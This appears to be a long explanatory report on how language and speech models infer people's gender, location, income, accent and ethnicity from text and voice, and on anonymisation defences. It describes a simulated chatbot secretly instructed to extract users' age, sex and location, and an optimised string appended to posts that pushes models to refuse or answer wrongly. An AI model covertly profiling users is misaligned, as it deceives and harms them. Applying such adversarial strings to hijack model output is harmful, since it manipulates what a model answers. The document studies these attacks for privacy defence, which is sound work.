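Real questions often contain more information than the ones in DAIQ. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tested what a provider could learn about users from a question and the model's reply. It concludes that even one query can reveal something substantial about the user, and that people worried about this should avoid models that run on a company's servers. A chatbot's operator can also seek out clues. Staab's team simulated this by having GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot was friendly but had secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex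 and location, while the users had instructions not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time and location 60.3%. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

### How often models refuse

GPT-5 declined to guess in DAIQ because it had no evidence. Given the X users' names and posts, the same model guessed gender with at least 94% accuracy, although the prompt allowed it to answer "unknown". Declining to guess without evidence is a reason to trust its guesses more, but it does not protect anyone whose texts contain clues.

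Models could also refuse to profile people, but in 2023 they rarely did. In the ETH Zurich study, OpenAI's and Meta's models refused no requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about subjects like domestic violence, which probably set off an unrelated safety filter. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still described profiling requests as harmless-looking prompts that do not trigger refusals.

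Panda and colleagues told models in the prompt to abstain when evidence was lacking, and guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. A few models still guessed that the writer was well educated. A company can add this instruction to its own chatbot to reduce careless guessing, but someone who wants to profile a stranger has no reason to use it.

### Rewriting until the guess fails

Writers who cannot rely on refusals can change their text before they post it. The simplest tools cover up names, places, dates and numbers. Staab's team ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool of this kind from Microsoft and replaced everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86%, but it was still 55% with the recognised place names removed. Across the attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the clues that human readers had found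 easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The tool can cover up "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues such as the hook turn. *Beyond PII* (2025), which studies how people try to estimate and prevent these inferences, also found that the tools do little against such clues.

A language model can remove such clues because it can find them. In the method that *GRASP* (2026) calls adversarial anonymisation, one model, the attacker, guesses the writer's attributes and gives its reasons. A second model uses those reasons to edit the text. The attacker then tries again, and the cycle repeats. For the Melbourne commuter, the attacker might first point to the hook turn, and the editor would write "waiting to turn" instead. If the comment also mentioned trams, the attacker might point to them in the next round. *GRASP* trains a single model to attack, edit and judge whether the result still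 reads well.

Yan and colleagues tested an established version of the loop and their own, which also gives the editor a list of the words that most influenced a model's guess. With GPT-4o as the editor, the established loop cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of synthetic comments from 68.4% to 26.3%, and the new version cut it to 23.8%. On SynthPAI, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 43.9% with the established loop and to 34.7% with the new version. A language model rated how well the edited texts kept their meaning, stayed readable and avoided invented details. With GPT-4o as the attacker, the established loop scored 88 out of 100 and the new version 87.

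Gender and income remained easier to guess than location. With the new version, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, fell from 73.6% to 6.9% for location, but only from 79.3% to 52.8% for gender and from 51.3% to 41.3% for income. If about half the writers were men, random guessing would get gender right about half the time, so the editing had removed nearly all the useful evidence. Location has thousands of possible answers, so a model without clues is almost always wrong. Income has only a few categories, but its accuracy fell by just 10 points, perhaps because so many of the things people write about, such as rent and holidays, give clues to their income.

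Users may only need to edit a few of their posts. Khan and colleagues found that deleting the few posts behind a guess reduced the attacker's success much more than deleting the same number at random, so a user could rewrite only 3 posts in 100. But the same attribute often shows up in several places, so after those edits the attacker may still infer it from clues it did not need the first time.

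If the editor runs on a company's servers, the company receives the original text, which is itself a privacy problem. Running the editor on a home computer avoids this, but home computers can usually run only small models. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), loops of this kind tend to ruin the text when small models run them, because they make edits without weighing the gain in privacy against the damage.

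### Planted text that makes a model refuse or guess wrong

Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of text to the end of a post without changing the user's words. A language model processes the post and the attacker's question as one sequence, so words in the post can affect its answer. The software starts with a handwritten phrase, swaps random pieces of it and keeps any change that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "I". Once "I" is likely enough, the software does the same for a second word such as "cannot" or "apologize". The model then tends to refuse to answer the question.

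This sharply reduced the accuracy of the models for which the team tuned the string. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B fell from 53.7% to 1.7%. Even if the attacker replaced each refusal with a random guess, the success rate was only 14.1%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer even after refusing, so the team tuned a string that pushed it towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%.

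Tuning the string requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, so the team could not do it for the GPT and Gemini models. A string tuned on three Llama models at once also reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 54.1% to zero, but that model belongs to the same family. Posts with the added string scored 98% on an automatic test of how closely their meaning matched the originals, though the test does not measure how strange a post looks with a stray string at the end. An attacker who notices the string can delete it, and a human reader can still make every inference that was possible before.

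### Removing only what the writer does not need

Rewriting can also remove details that a post needs. Someone who asks for advice about childcare during night shifts needs to mention the child and the shifts, but not the city. Shen and colleagues built a system in which a language model first identifies the writer's purpose, such as asking for information, expressing feelings or presenting an identity. The model lists the clues to each attribute and decides how much of each to keep for that purpose, on a five-step scale from almost no change to complete removal. It then rewrites the text within those limits.

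The table compares this system with two other methods on Reddit-style texts. The first four columns give the share of a language model's guesses that were correct, so lower is better for the writer. The last column is a rating of how much of the meaning each method preserved.

| Text | All eight attributes | Gender | Income | Location | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 89.0% | 73.6% | 59.3% | 100% |
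| Names, places and numbers covered up | 41.1% | 78.7% | 75.5% | 10.2% | 78.7% |
| Attacker and editor in a loop | 36.5% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 16.3% | 83.3% |
| Only unneeded details removed | 35.3% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 95.6% |

On these texts, the selective system, which removes only unneeded details, protected people about as well as the loop and kept much more of the meaning. On SynthPAI, the loop cut average accuracy to 33.4% and kept 84.7% of the meaning, while the selective system cut it only to 41.0% but kept 98.1%. The selective system gave similar results with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

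None of the methods hid gender or income well. The selective system left income as easy to guess as before, which may be the right result if people were writing about money. The system keeps whatever the writer's purpose requires, so it cannot hide an attribute that the post is about. It also relies on a model to judge that purpose. Of the models compared, Gemini 3 Pro agreed best with human labels, but far from perfectly.

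### What protection costs a dialect speaker

The tests of these defences cover age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location and place of birth, but not ethnicity, the attribute AAE most directly indicates. Their good results therefore show that software can remove mentions of a hook turn or a job title, but not that it can hide a dialect while keeping the writer's meaning.

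Protecting a writer of standard English usually means changing a few facts, but the grammar of AAE can itself reveal a writer's ethnicity. Removing that clue would mean rewriting many sentences into the standard variety, including ones that contain no personal information. Writers with a high dialect density would have to change the most. The rewritten text may also give a false impression. Tonneau and colleagues' models guessed that users were White unless something suggested otherwise, so they would often classify an AAE speaker as White after an editor had standardised the text.

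Rewriting can also change the meaning. An editor that changed "My brother be working nights" to "My brother is working nights" would remove the habitual "be", which marks a routine, and the new sentence could describe a temporary arrangement. Such errors are likely because language models handle AAE worse than standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites one study in which models routinely distorted the feelings that AAE speakers expressed, and another in which reward models, which score a language model's possible replies during training, tended to prefer standard English.

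The usual measures of lost meaning could miss this harm. If a language model or similarity score rates the two sentences about the brother as equivalent, it will record no loss. These measures also don't count the loss of a writer's own voice, since two texts can convey the same facts and still sound as if different people wrote them.

Polishing a text with an ordinary writing assistant also makes its writer's traits somewhat harder to infer. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish texts that people had written without help. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95, but the texts varied 21% to 50% less in complexity. The models also strengthened patterns typical of dominant groups and weakened others, so the writers who had sounded least like those groups lost the most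 of their own style. Traits such as personality and political leaning became harder to predict from the texts, but could still be predicted.

A dialect speaker may still choose to standardise a text, especially since models can judge people more harshly when they write in African American English. Shen and colleagues treat presenting an identity as a purpose of writing, so their approach could in principle keep the dialect where it serves that purpose, but the dialect would then remain a clue to the writer's ethnicity. Planted strings would also leave the grammar intact, but they work only against the models they were tuned for and close relatives of those models.

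## Inferring attributes from the voice, and altering the voice to prevent it

A transcript of "My brother be working nights" preserves the habitual "be", but not the speaker's pitch or whether she pronounced the r in "brother". Speech language models take audio as direct input, so they receive these clues, unlike software that works on transcripts. Anyone with a recording can ask such a model to guess the speaker's sex, accent or income.

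### Pitch, resonance, vowels and rhythm

When a person speaks, two folds of tissue in the larynx vibrate, and listeners hear the speed of the vibration as pitch. The folds vibrate about 120 times a second in a typical man and about 200 times in a typical woman. Most of this difference is anatomical, since testosterone lengthens and thickens the folds at puberty.

The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies more than others. The strengthened frequencies, called resonances, depend on the distance from the larynx to the lips, roughly 17.5 cm in men and 14.5 cm in women. A simple model treats this passage as a pipe closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the length. This gives 350 ÷ (4 × 0.175), or 500 vibrations a second, for men and about 600 for women. The higher resonances differ by the same proportion. Sex is easy to guess from a voice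 because pitch and resonance both differ a lot between most men and most women.

Habit also affects how a voice sounds. Boys and girls differ little in vocal anatomy before puberty, yet listeners can often tell them apart by voice. A transgender woman who transitioned as an adult keeps her longer vocal folds, but she may have trained herself to speak with a higher pitch and a brighter resonance. A program that can only label voices male or female may label hers incorrectly.

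Vowel quality is almost entirely learned. Speakers make "bit" and "bet" sound different by moving the tongue, lips and jaw, which changes the shape of the vocal tract and therefore its resonances. The same movements distinguish the old Norwich vowel in "top" from the standard one. Software has to separate these learned differences from anatomy, because a shorter vocal tract and a different tongue position can both raise a resonance. Rhythm, the timing of syllables and pauses, is learned too, and people often carry the rhythm of their first language into English.

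An accent is therefore a clue to the people someone grew up among. A child of Korean parents who grows up in Glasgow will sound Glaswegian. Accents are harder to identify than sex because there are many of them, neighbouring ones blend into each other, and people who have moved may mix several.

Class is harder still to infer. It has no anatomical basis, and it often shows only in how frequently people use the same pronunciations. Even a gap as wide as the one between Norwich's working and middle classes in saying "walkin'" for "walking" is hard to detect in a ten-second clip, which may contain one "-ing" word or none. The listener also has to know the local norms, since dropping the r suggested low status in 1960s Manhattan but does not in London.

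### From sound to a guess

Software first cuts the sound into short overlapping windows. A typical system records 16,000 measurements a second and uses windows of 400 measurements, with a new window starting every 160 measurements. One second of sound then contains 98 complete windows. An encoder turns each window into a list of numbers.

In a speech language model, a second component converts these lists into the kind of numbers the model uses for words, and the model processes sound and text together. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models that reduce sound to a limited set of units risk losing cues from the voice that models using continuous numbers keep.

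A simpler method is to train a dedicated classifier. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) condensed each clip into 192 numbers with a network built to recognise individual speakers. They then trained small classifiers on more than a million YouTube clips of about 6,000 celebrities. They took the speakers' dates of birth, professions and nationalities from Wikipedia, and used nationality as a proxy for accent. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on speakers they weren't trained on. "Random" means guessing categories in proportion to how common they are.

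| Attribute (number of categories) | Random | One clip | All of a speaker's clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Accent (29) | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession (6) | 42% | 53% | 60% |
| Age (3) | 71% | 76% | 83% |

One clip is enough to infer gender. It raises accuracy by 25 points for accent and 11 for profession, which is the closest of the four attributes to class. The profession result may not come entirely from the voice. Athletes and actors tend to give interviews in different places, so the network may be picking up differences in the recordings.

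### The HearSay benchmark

These classifiers were trained on over a million labelled examples. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general speech language models could make such guesses without being trained to. An earlier benchmark, *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), took some of its material from television dramas, in which actors put on their characters' accents and manners. HearSay uses 22,064 clips of real people, mostly from videos of public lectures.

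The HearSay team had software extract personal details from the lecturers' official biographies and public records. They discarded any details the software had inferred, and people checked the rest. The clips for weight, health and some ages came from existing datasets. The health clips are coughs, sighs and laughter rather than speech.

The team then asked 13 models to infer eight attributes. The prompt told each model to act as a forensic profiler and judge only physical qualities of the voice, such as pitch and resonance, not the meaning of the words. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the answers with the labels and counted refusals as wrong. The table compares the results with the accuracy of random guessing among the benchmark's categories, for example three for income and seven for accent.

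| Attribute | Chance | Average of nine open models | Average of four closed models | Best of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.9% | 65.9% | 96.4% |
| Accent | 14.3% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 54.1% |
| Age | 25% | 30.5% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Education | 25% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 58.3% |
| Social class | 33.3% | 26.6% | 25.3% | 47.2% |
| Income | 33.3% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
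| Health | 50% | 42.9% | 40.4% | 49.6% |

The models did well at inferring gender and were well above chance on accent, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54.1%, almost four times the chance level. For education, social class and income, the average open model did worse than random guessing. Refusals explain only part of this. The open models refused about 20% of the income questions, and about 32% of the answers they did give were right, which is no better than chance.

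The paper's claim that models can profile social attributes therefore rests on a few models, and the best of 13 scores is partly a matter of luck. The 61.2% for income belongs to Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which also had the best score for education. The same model got only 8.0% for social class, although it refused almost none of those questions. A model that could infer wealth from a voice should do at least passably on both income and class. The two scores look more like the result of a model tending to give the same answer, which happened to match many income labels and few class labels.

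The closed models' low averages are also a poor measure of what they can detect in a voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model scored 4.3% for gender and refused 63% of the questions. Only about 12% of its remaining answers were right, far worse than chance, so many of them were probably evasive replies that the grader did not count as refusals.

Grading was sometimes generous too. In the team's published examples, "50–60 years old" counted as correct both for a speaker labelled "senior adult" and for one labelled "elderly", and "Master's or Doctorate" counted as correct for a speaker with a master's degree. The published prompt also does not list the possible categories, so a model could give a sensible answer that matched none of them. The theoretical chance levels may therefore be too high for some attributes and too low for others.

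### Whether the models used only the voice

The HearSay team concluded that the models inferred these attributes from the voice alone, based on a control in which the models received only a transcript of each clip. Accuracy in the control was well below both chance and the accuracy with audio.

This control has two weaknesses. A model that learned nothing from the transcript and guessed should score at about chance. A score far below that suggests the models refused, hedged or gave unusable answers, so it doesn't measure how much information the words contained. A model that receives audio also hears the words, and it may not ignore them even when instructed to.

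Lecture recordings also contain other clues, such as the hall's echo, the microphone and the lecturer's practised delivery. People who give public lectures are mostly well educated. Some of the models' explanations mention such clues. One inferred a doctorate partly because the speech was "delivered in a formal, academic setting". Another cited vocabulary and sentence structure as signs of a middle-class speaker, despite the instruction to ignore content.

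The models' explanations don't reliably show what they based an inference on, but they show how loose the reasoning can be. In two examples that the team presents as correct inferences, one explanation gives a high pitch as a sign of little formal education and a lower-class background, and the other gives it as a sign of good education and an upper-class background.

The team also gave the models empty audio to find out which answers they gave most often without any evidence. MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio gave much the same spread of answers with a voice as without one. Yet MERaLiON scored 51.7% for income. If the voice had little effect on its answers, the score probably came from lenient grading or from one income category being more common than the others, though the team describes the categories as well balanced.

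The evidence is clearest for accent. The explanations for several accent clips mention the words "Stella", "slabs", "snack" and "Wednesday", which all come from a short passage that people from around the world read aloud for a well-known online archive. If everyone says the same words, a model can only use the sound. No such test exists for income. It would require people of different incomes to read the same passage in similar rooms.

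Step-by-step reasoning improved Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1 points and on income by 10.8, while other models got worse. These figures are hard to interpret, because Kimi-Audio supposedly lost 13.7 points on income even though it scored only 2.0% in the main test. The team got clearer results when it told six models to avoid speculating about sensitive attributes. The refusal rate for income rose from 28% to almost 100%, but for gender it stayed below 1%.

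### A second test on the same clips

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 tests of how speech models behave. One used 2,345 of the HearSay clips to test eight models or model versions, with questions about education, health, income, social class and weight, but not gender or accent. Unlike HearSay, VoxSafeBench reports accuracy only on the questions a model answered. The table shows six of the models.

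| Model | Refused, all five attributes | Education | Income | Social class | Accuracy, all five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% | about 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 24.7% | 51.7% | 18.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.3% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 26.9% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o audio | 44.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% | 1.4% | 36.3% |
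| Kimi-Audio | 16.9% | 19.5% | 16.1% | 50.5% | 34.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 0.1% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 26.4% |

Most of the models hardly ever refused to profile a stranger. GPT-4o was the exception. It refused 98% of the income questions, so its 50% figure for income is based on about ten answers.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7% on income, where chance is 33.3%, but did far worse than chance on social class. Over all five attributes, it did about as well as random guessing. Only Gemini 3 Pro did noticeably better than chance overall, by about six points. Unlike Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-Audio did well on class and poorly on income.

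Qwen3-Omni scored only 1.4% on social class, though it answered nearly all of those questions and random guessing would have been right a third of the time. It must have kept giving an answer that was almost never the label. Such a habit can just as easily produce a very high score, depending on which labels are common. Counts of how often each model chose each category would show whether the 51.7% comes from information in the voice or from a habit like this, but the paper gives only the accuracies.

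Because VoxSafeBench reuses the same clips and labels, it cannot confirm HearSay's results independently. Lecture settings and doubtful chance levels would affect both.

### Naming an accent

A third study, *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, March 2026), found that three speech language models could barely recognise accents. The models had to name the accent in recordings that covered six: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British English. They were right in 35 of 180 cases (19.4%), against 16.7% by chance.

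The models answered "US English" 171 times, so they got all 30 American recordings right and nearly all of the others wrong. They never identified a Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American accent. Five of the nine answers that named another accent were correct, which is too few to prove much but suggests that these answers were sometimes based on real evidence. Text models behave similarly when they assume that a writer is White unless something suggests otherwise.

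Qwen3-Omni inferred gender correctly 98.3% of the time, OmniVinci 78.3%, and LFM2-Audio 50%, which is no better than chance.

Much of the gap between HearSay's 54.1% for accent and this study's 19.4% comes from the choice of models. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three at accents, scored 25.0% here against a chance level of 16.7%. Its close relative Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 28.4% in HearSay, where chance was 14.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the 54.1%, was not tested in the March study.

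The recordings differ too. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used synthetic speech cloned from one male and one female voice per accent. This kept the words identical but may have weakened the accents. Transcription software made about as many errors on each accent, which shows that the clips were equally intelligible, but that could be because cloning made the accents milder.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the question is. VoxSafeBench asked only whether an accent sounded native or non-native. Gemini 3 Pro was right 90% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 82%, compared with 98.5% for human listeners and 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Omni could usually tell whether an accent was foreign, although it rarely named the right one. An official checking an asylum seeker's stated origin needs to know which accent it is.

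A specialised classifier gives a better idea of how much information the sound contains. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, tested one on 1,300 recordings in 13 English accents, from speakers who were not in its training data. It was right 57% of the time, against 7.7% by chance. It recognised 88% of South Asian clips but only 20% of American ones and 15% of Malaysian and Singaporean ones. American English, the general models' default answer, was therefore one of the accents the classifier recognised least often.

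A model may also react to an accent that it cannot identify. The models in the March study gave somewhat less helpful advice to speakers with some accents than to others, even though they labelled almost everyone American.

### Several weak guesses about one person

A single attribute seldom identifies anyone, since millions of people share a gender, an age group or an accent, but a combination of attributes can. Rahman and colleagues described 72 of their celebrities by gender, age group, nationality and profession, then counted how many of the 72 had each profile. For example, if exactly two of them were Irish male actors in the same age group, each would belong to a group of two.

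Based on their true attributes, 38.9% of the speakers had a profile that nobody else shared, and 65.3% were in groups smaller than five. Based on the attributes that the classifiers inferred from all of a person's clips, 31.9% were unique, but 68.1% were in groups smaller than five. The classifiers' errors therefore did not reliably hide people. Some speakers blended into a larger group, while others became more unusual because the classifiers gave them an attribute they didn't have.

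The group sizes depend on how many people the attacker is considering. A profile that is unique among 72 celebrities would fit thousands of people in a city, so it identifies someone only if the attacker already has a short list, such as the staff of one office.

The team also simulated an attack in which the attacker has one clip of an unknown speaker and many labelled clips of all 72 people, and infers a profile for each. If the unknown speaker's profile matches one person's, the attacker names that person. If it matches several, the attacker picks one of them at random. The attack succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random pick. It succeeded slightly less often, 28% of the time, when the attacker knew everyone's true attributes instead of inferring them. Consistent mistakes explain the difference. If a classifier always takes a certain Australian for a New Zealander, the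 mistake appears in both profiles and they still match.

These rates may exaggerate the danger. In one variant, the team altered the unknown speaker's voice and compared the inferred profile with everyone's true attributes. The attack reportedly succeeded 38% of the time with one type of altered speech. But matching the right person requires getting all four attributes right, and the classifier got the profession right for only 26% of those clips, so the 38% cannot hold for all the speakers. It may leave out those whose profile matched nobody, in which case the 33% would be too high as well.

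### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymisation means changing a recording so that listeners and software cannot tell who is speaking, while the words remain intelligible. Much of the research takes place in the VoicePrivacy Challenges. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) describes them as a game in which users process their speech before sharing it and attackers try to learn about the users from the processed speech. The paper lists age, gender, ethnic origin and socioeconomic status among the things that speech can reveal. But systems in the 2024 contest only had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion.

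*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) measures privacy against an attacker who has several earlier recordings of the target and the same anonymisation software as the user. The attacker's program scores how similar two voices are and accepts them as the same person above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the program accept fewer strangers but reject more genuine matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of error are equally common. It is 0% for a perfect attacker and 50% for one who guesses at random, so a higher rate means better privacy.

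One baseline system shifts the voice's resonances by a mathematical formula. Another transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript. A third compresses the speech into a sequence of small sound units and rebuilds it in someone else's voice. A fourth takes the internal representation that speech recognition software computes, rounds it to the nearest of a fixed set of patterns to discard personal detail, and generates new speech from the result.

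Rahman and colleagues ran their attribute classifiers on speech from all four systems, and Bakari and colleagues ran their accent classifier on speech from the last three. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Speech | Gender | Nationality | One of 13 accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 55% | 39% | 7.7% |
| Unaltered | 99% | 64% | 56.8% |
| Shifted resonances | 80% | 52% | not tested |
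| Transcript read by a synthetic voice | 47% | 38% | 9.8% |
| Rebuilt from sound units | 67% | 38% | 27.9% |
| Rebuilt from rounded recogniser patterns | 53% | 49% | 7.7% |

Shifting the resonances hides gender poorly because it barely changes the pitch. The synthetic voice and the rounding system removed nearly all the information about gender and accent. The rounding system's 49% for nationality may not come from traces of the speakers' original accents. Its output tends to sound North American, and one nationality must be very common among the celebrities for random guessing to reach 39%. If that nationality is American, a classifier that detected an American accent in every recording would often be right.

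The gender and nationality figures also come from classifiers trained only on unaltered speech. An attacker who had the anonymisation software could run labelled recordings through it, train new classifiers on the output, and probably get more accurate results.

Bakari and colleagues warn that anonymisation protects some accents less than others. The clearest case is the system that rebuilds speech from sound units, where the accent classifier still recognised 62% of speakers from England but only 2% of those from Malaysia. Their evidence about Canadians is less convincing. The classifier recognised 67% of Canadian speakers after a synthetic voice had read the transcripts, but its overall accuracy was only 9.8%. It was probably labelling most clips "Canadian" or "American" because the synthetic voice sounded that way, so an attacker would learn nothing about the original speaker from the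 label.

### Accent and rhythm after anonymisation

A voice has qualities besides its timbre, the characteristic tone that pitch and resonance give it. Bakari and colleagues compared three attackers on altered speech: one that used mainly timbre, one that used rhythm, melody and speaking style, and one that used accent. On speech rebuilt from sound units, the timbre attacker had an equal error rate of 49.5%, which suggests almost perfect privacy, but the rhythm and style attacker had a rate of 32.0%. On one contest entry, the rates were 35.9% for the timbre attacker and 22.1% for the rhythm and style attacker.

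The accent attacker was less successful, with rates of 44.2% and 38.6% on the same two systems. Accent therefore helps to identify people, but in these tests, rhythm and style as a whole revealed more about identity. This is partly because the contest rewards systems for preserving emotion, which requires them to keep much of the melody and timing through which people express it.

To remove more of the accent, the team changed the last stage of the sound-unit system so that it also used the letters of the transcript, which pushed its output towards standard pronunciation. The accent classifier's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 18.4%. Its success with speakers from England fell from 62% to 25%, but with Filipino speakers it rose from 34% to 39%.

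A system that gives everyone the same accent would make accents useless to attackers, but it would make a Scottish speaker sound American. Bakari and colleagues argue that designers should weigh privacy against fairness, and that systems should make all accents equally hard to identify.

### Grammar and word choice after anonymisation

Changing a speaker's voice does not change their grammar. "My brother be working nights" keeps the same words in the new voice, and an attacker can transcribe the recording and use any of the text methods on it. For a speaker of African American English, anonymisation may remove the accent but keep the dialect. However, a system that works from a transcript can change the dialect by accident. If the recogniser transcribes "be working" as "is working", the synthetic speech will lose both the clue to the dialect and the original meaning.

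In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out that voice anonymization contests usually test short, separate utterances, while real recordings are often interviews, meetings or phone calls. With many utterances from one person, an attacker can recognise the speaker by vocabulary, sentence structure and favourite phrases, even if the voice is completely disguised. The team tried this attack on telephone conversations and found that paraphrasing the speech was an effective defence.

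That result concerns identifying the speaker, not inferring which groups the speaker belongs to. Paraphrasing written posts barely reduced a language model's accuracy on attributes such as gender, because the posts still contained the same facts. A paraphrased phone call about collecting a brother's children from school would also keep its facts, but it would probably lose the habitual "be", since paraphrasing software tends towards standard English. A linguist could then learn nothing about the speaker's dialect from the recording, while someone could still guess the speaker's gender from the childcare.

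## Why a group pattern seldom settles an individual case

Altering a text or a voice protects people by removing clues, but people who change nothing still have some protection, because guesses about individuals are often wrong even when the group difference behind them is real. One reason is arithmetic, and another is that members of a group differ from one another, however long the text is.

### One detector in two places

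Suppose a detector flags speakers in recordings who seem to belong to a particular ethnic group. It flags 70% of the group's members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Group is 8.6% of the population | Group is 30% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 86 | 300 |
| Members flagged | 60 | 210 |
| Other people | 914 | 700 |
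| Other people flagged | 91 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 75% |

Suppose a detector flags 70% of a group's members and 10% of everyone else. Where the group is a small enough share of the population, most of the flags are wrong, because 10% of everyone else is more people than 70% of the members. The same detector is right about most of the people it flags where the group is large enough.

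A flag is seven times as likely for a member of the group (70%) as for someone else (10%). This figure, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds of membership, as the word ratios in a trained classifier do. If the group is 8.6% of the population, the odds start at about 1 to 10.6, so an analyst would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to be 95% sure that someone is a member.

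The analyst also has to choose which population to take the base rate from. Suppose a group makes up 8.6% of the country but 30% of one town, and someone calls a national helpline from that town. If the caller is flagged as a member of the group, an analyst who knows where the call came from would put the chance that the flag is correct at 75%, while one who doesn't would put it at 40%. The analyst can't tell from the sound of the recording which base rate to use.

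### Why more text may not help

Collecting more speech seems the obvious remedy. Suppose that, on average, speakers in group A use a feature in half of the places where they could, and speakers in group B use it in a fifth. One person uses it in 4 out of 10 such places.

If every member of a group had exactly the group's average rate, each opportunity would be like tossing a weighted coin. The chance of 4 uses in 10 would be 20.5% for a member of A and 8.8% for a member of B, a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of A. With 40 uses in 100, that ratio would be raised to the tenth power, giving about 4,700, which would settle which group the person belonged to.

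Real speakers in the same group have different rates. Suppose the rates in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.2 in A and 0.15 in B. About two-thirds of A then have rates between 0.3 and 0.7, and about two-thirds of B between 0.05 and 0.35. With unlimited text, an analyst would know this speaker's own rate exactly. If it were 0.4, the analyst would then need to compare how common that rate is in each group, which depends on the height of each curve at 0.4. The height is proportional to e^(−z²/2) ÷ SD, where z is the distance from the group's average in standard deviations.

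- Group A: z = 0.5, so the height is 0.882 ÷ 0.2 = 4.41.
- Group B: z = 1.33, so the height is 0.411 ÷ 0.15 = 2.74.

The likelihood ratio is 4.41 ÷ 2.74, or about 1.6. If the groups are the same size, there is a 62% probability that the speaker belongs to A, and more recordings of the speaker will not raise it. The bell curve is an approximation, since a rate cannot fall below zero. A curve that stays between 0 and 1 gives a ratio of about 1.9, so the speaker is still nearly as hard to place.

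More text gives a better estimate of a person's own rate, but that helps only if the rate is unusual in one of the groups. A true rate of 0.6 is 23 times as common in group A as in group B, and a rate of 0.1 is 8 times as common in B as in A. If the groups were the same size, a program given everyone's exact rate would still put about 19% of people in the wrong group. The error would be higher in practice, because people's rates change from one situation to another.

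### One model and 1,000 surveyed people

Pagan and colleagues asked three models to infer nine attributes of an author from the text of a post alone. The authors were 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey, so the guesses could be checked against their answers. The posts averaged 92 characters. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answered for 75% to 99%.

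Claude's guesses about race were right 79% of the time, but 79% of the panel was White, so always answering "White" would have scored the same. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors, 17% of Black authors and 22% of Hispanic authors. For Asian authors, mixed-race authors and authors in other categories, the figure was between 0% and 3%.

Base rates explain part of this, because White authors outnumbered Black authors by about nine to one. A program that tries to be right as often as possible should answer "White" unless a Black author would be more than nine times as likely as a White author to write the post, and few 92-character posts give evidence that strong. Claude labelled 17% of Black authors as Black and at most 4% of White authors, so it was at least four times as likely to apply the label to a Black author as to a White one. But 17% of the Black authors is about 15 people,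 and 4% of the White authors is about 31. If Claude had labelled half of those 31 as Black, its guess of "Black" would have been right only about half the time.

Claude did somewhat better than a baseline of always naming the most common category on gender (69% against 54%) and political ideology (35% against 31%). It did no better than the baseline on the other six attributes, which included income and education. A single short post is a hard test, and stronger models with whole posting histories can do far better, but the same base rates still apply.

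### People who write unlike their group

Some people's language consistently differs from their group's average, so a larger sample of it makes a wrong guess more confident. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012), Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen looked for such people among 14,464 American Twitter users. A classifier that counted words got the users' gender right 88% of the time. The researchers then ignored gender and used software to group users who used similar words.

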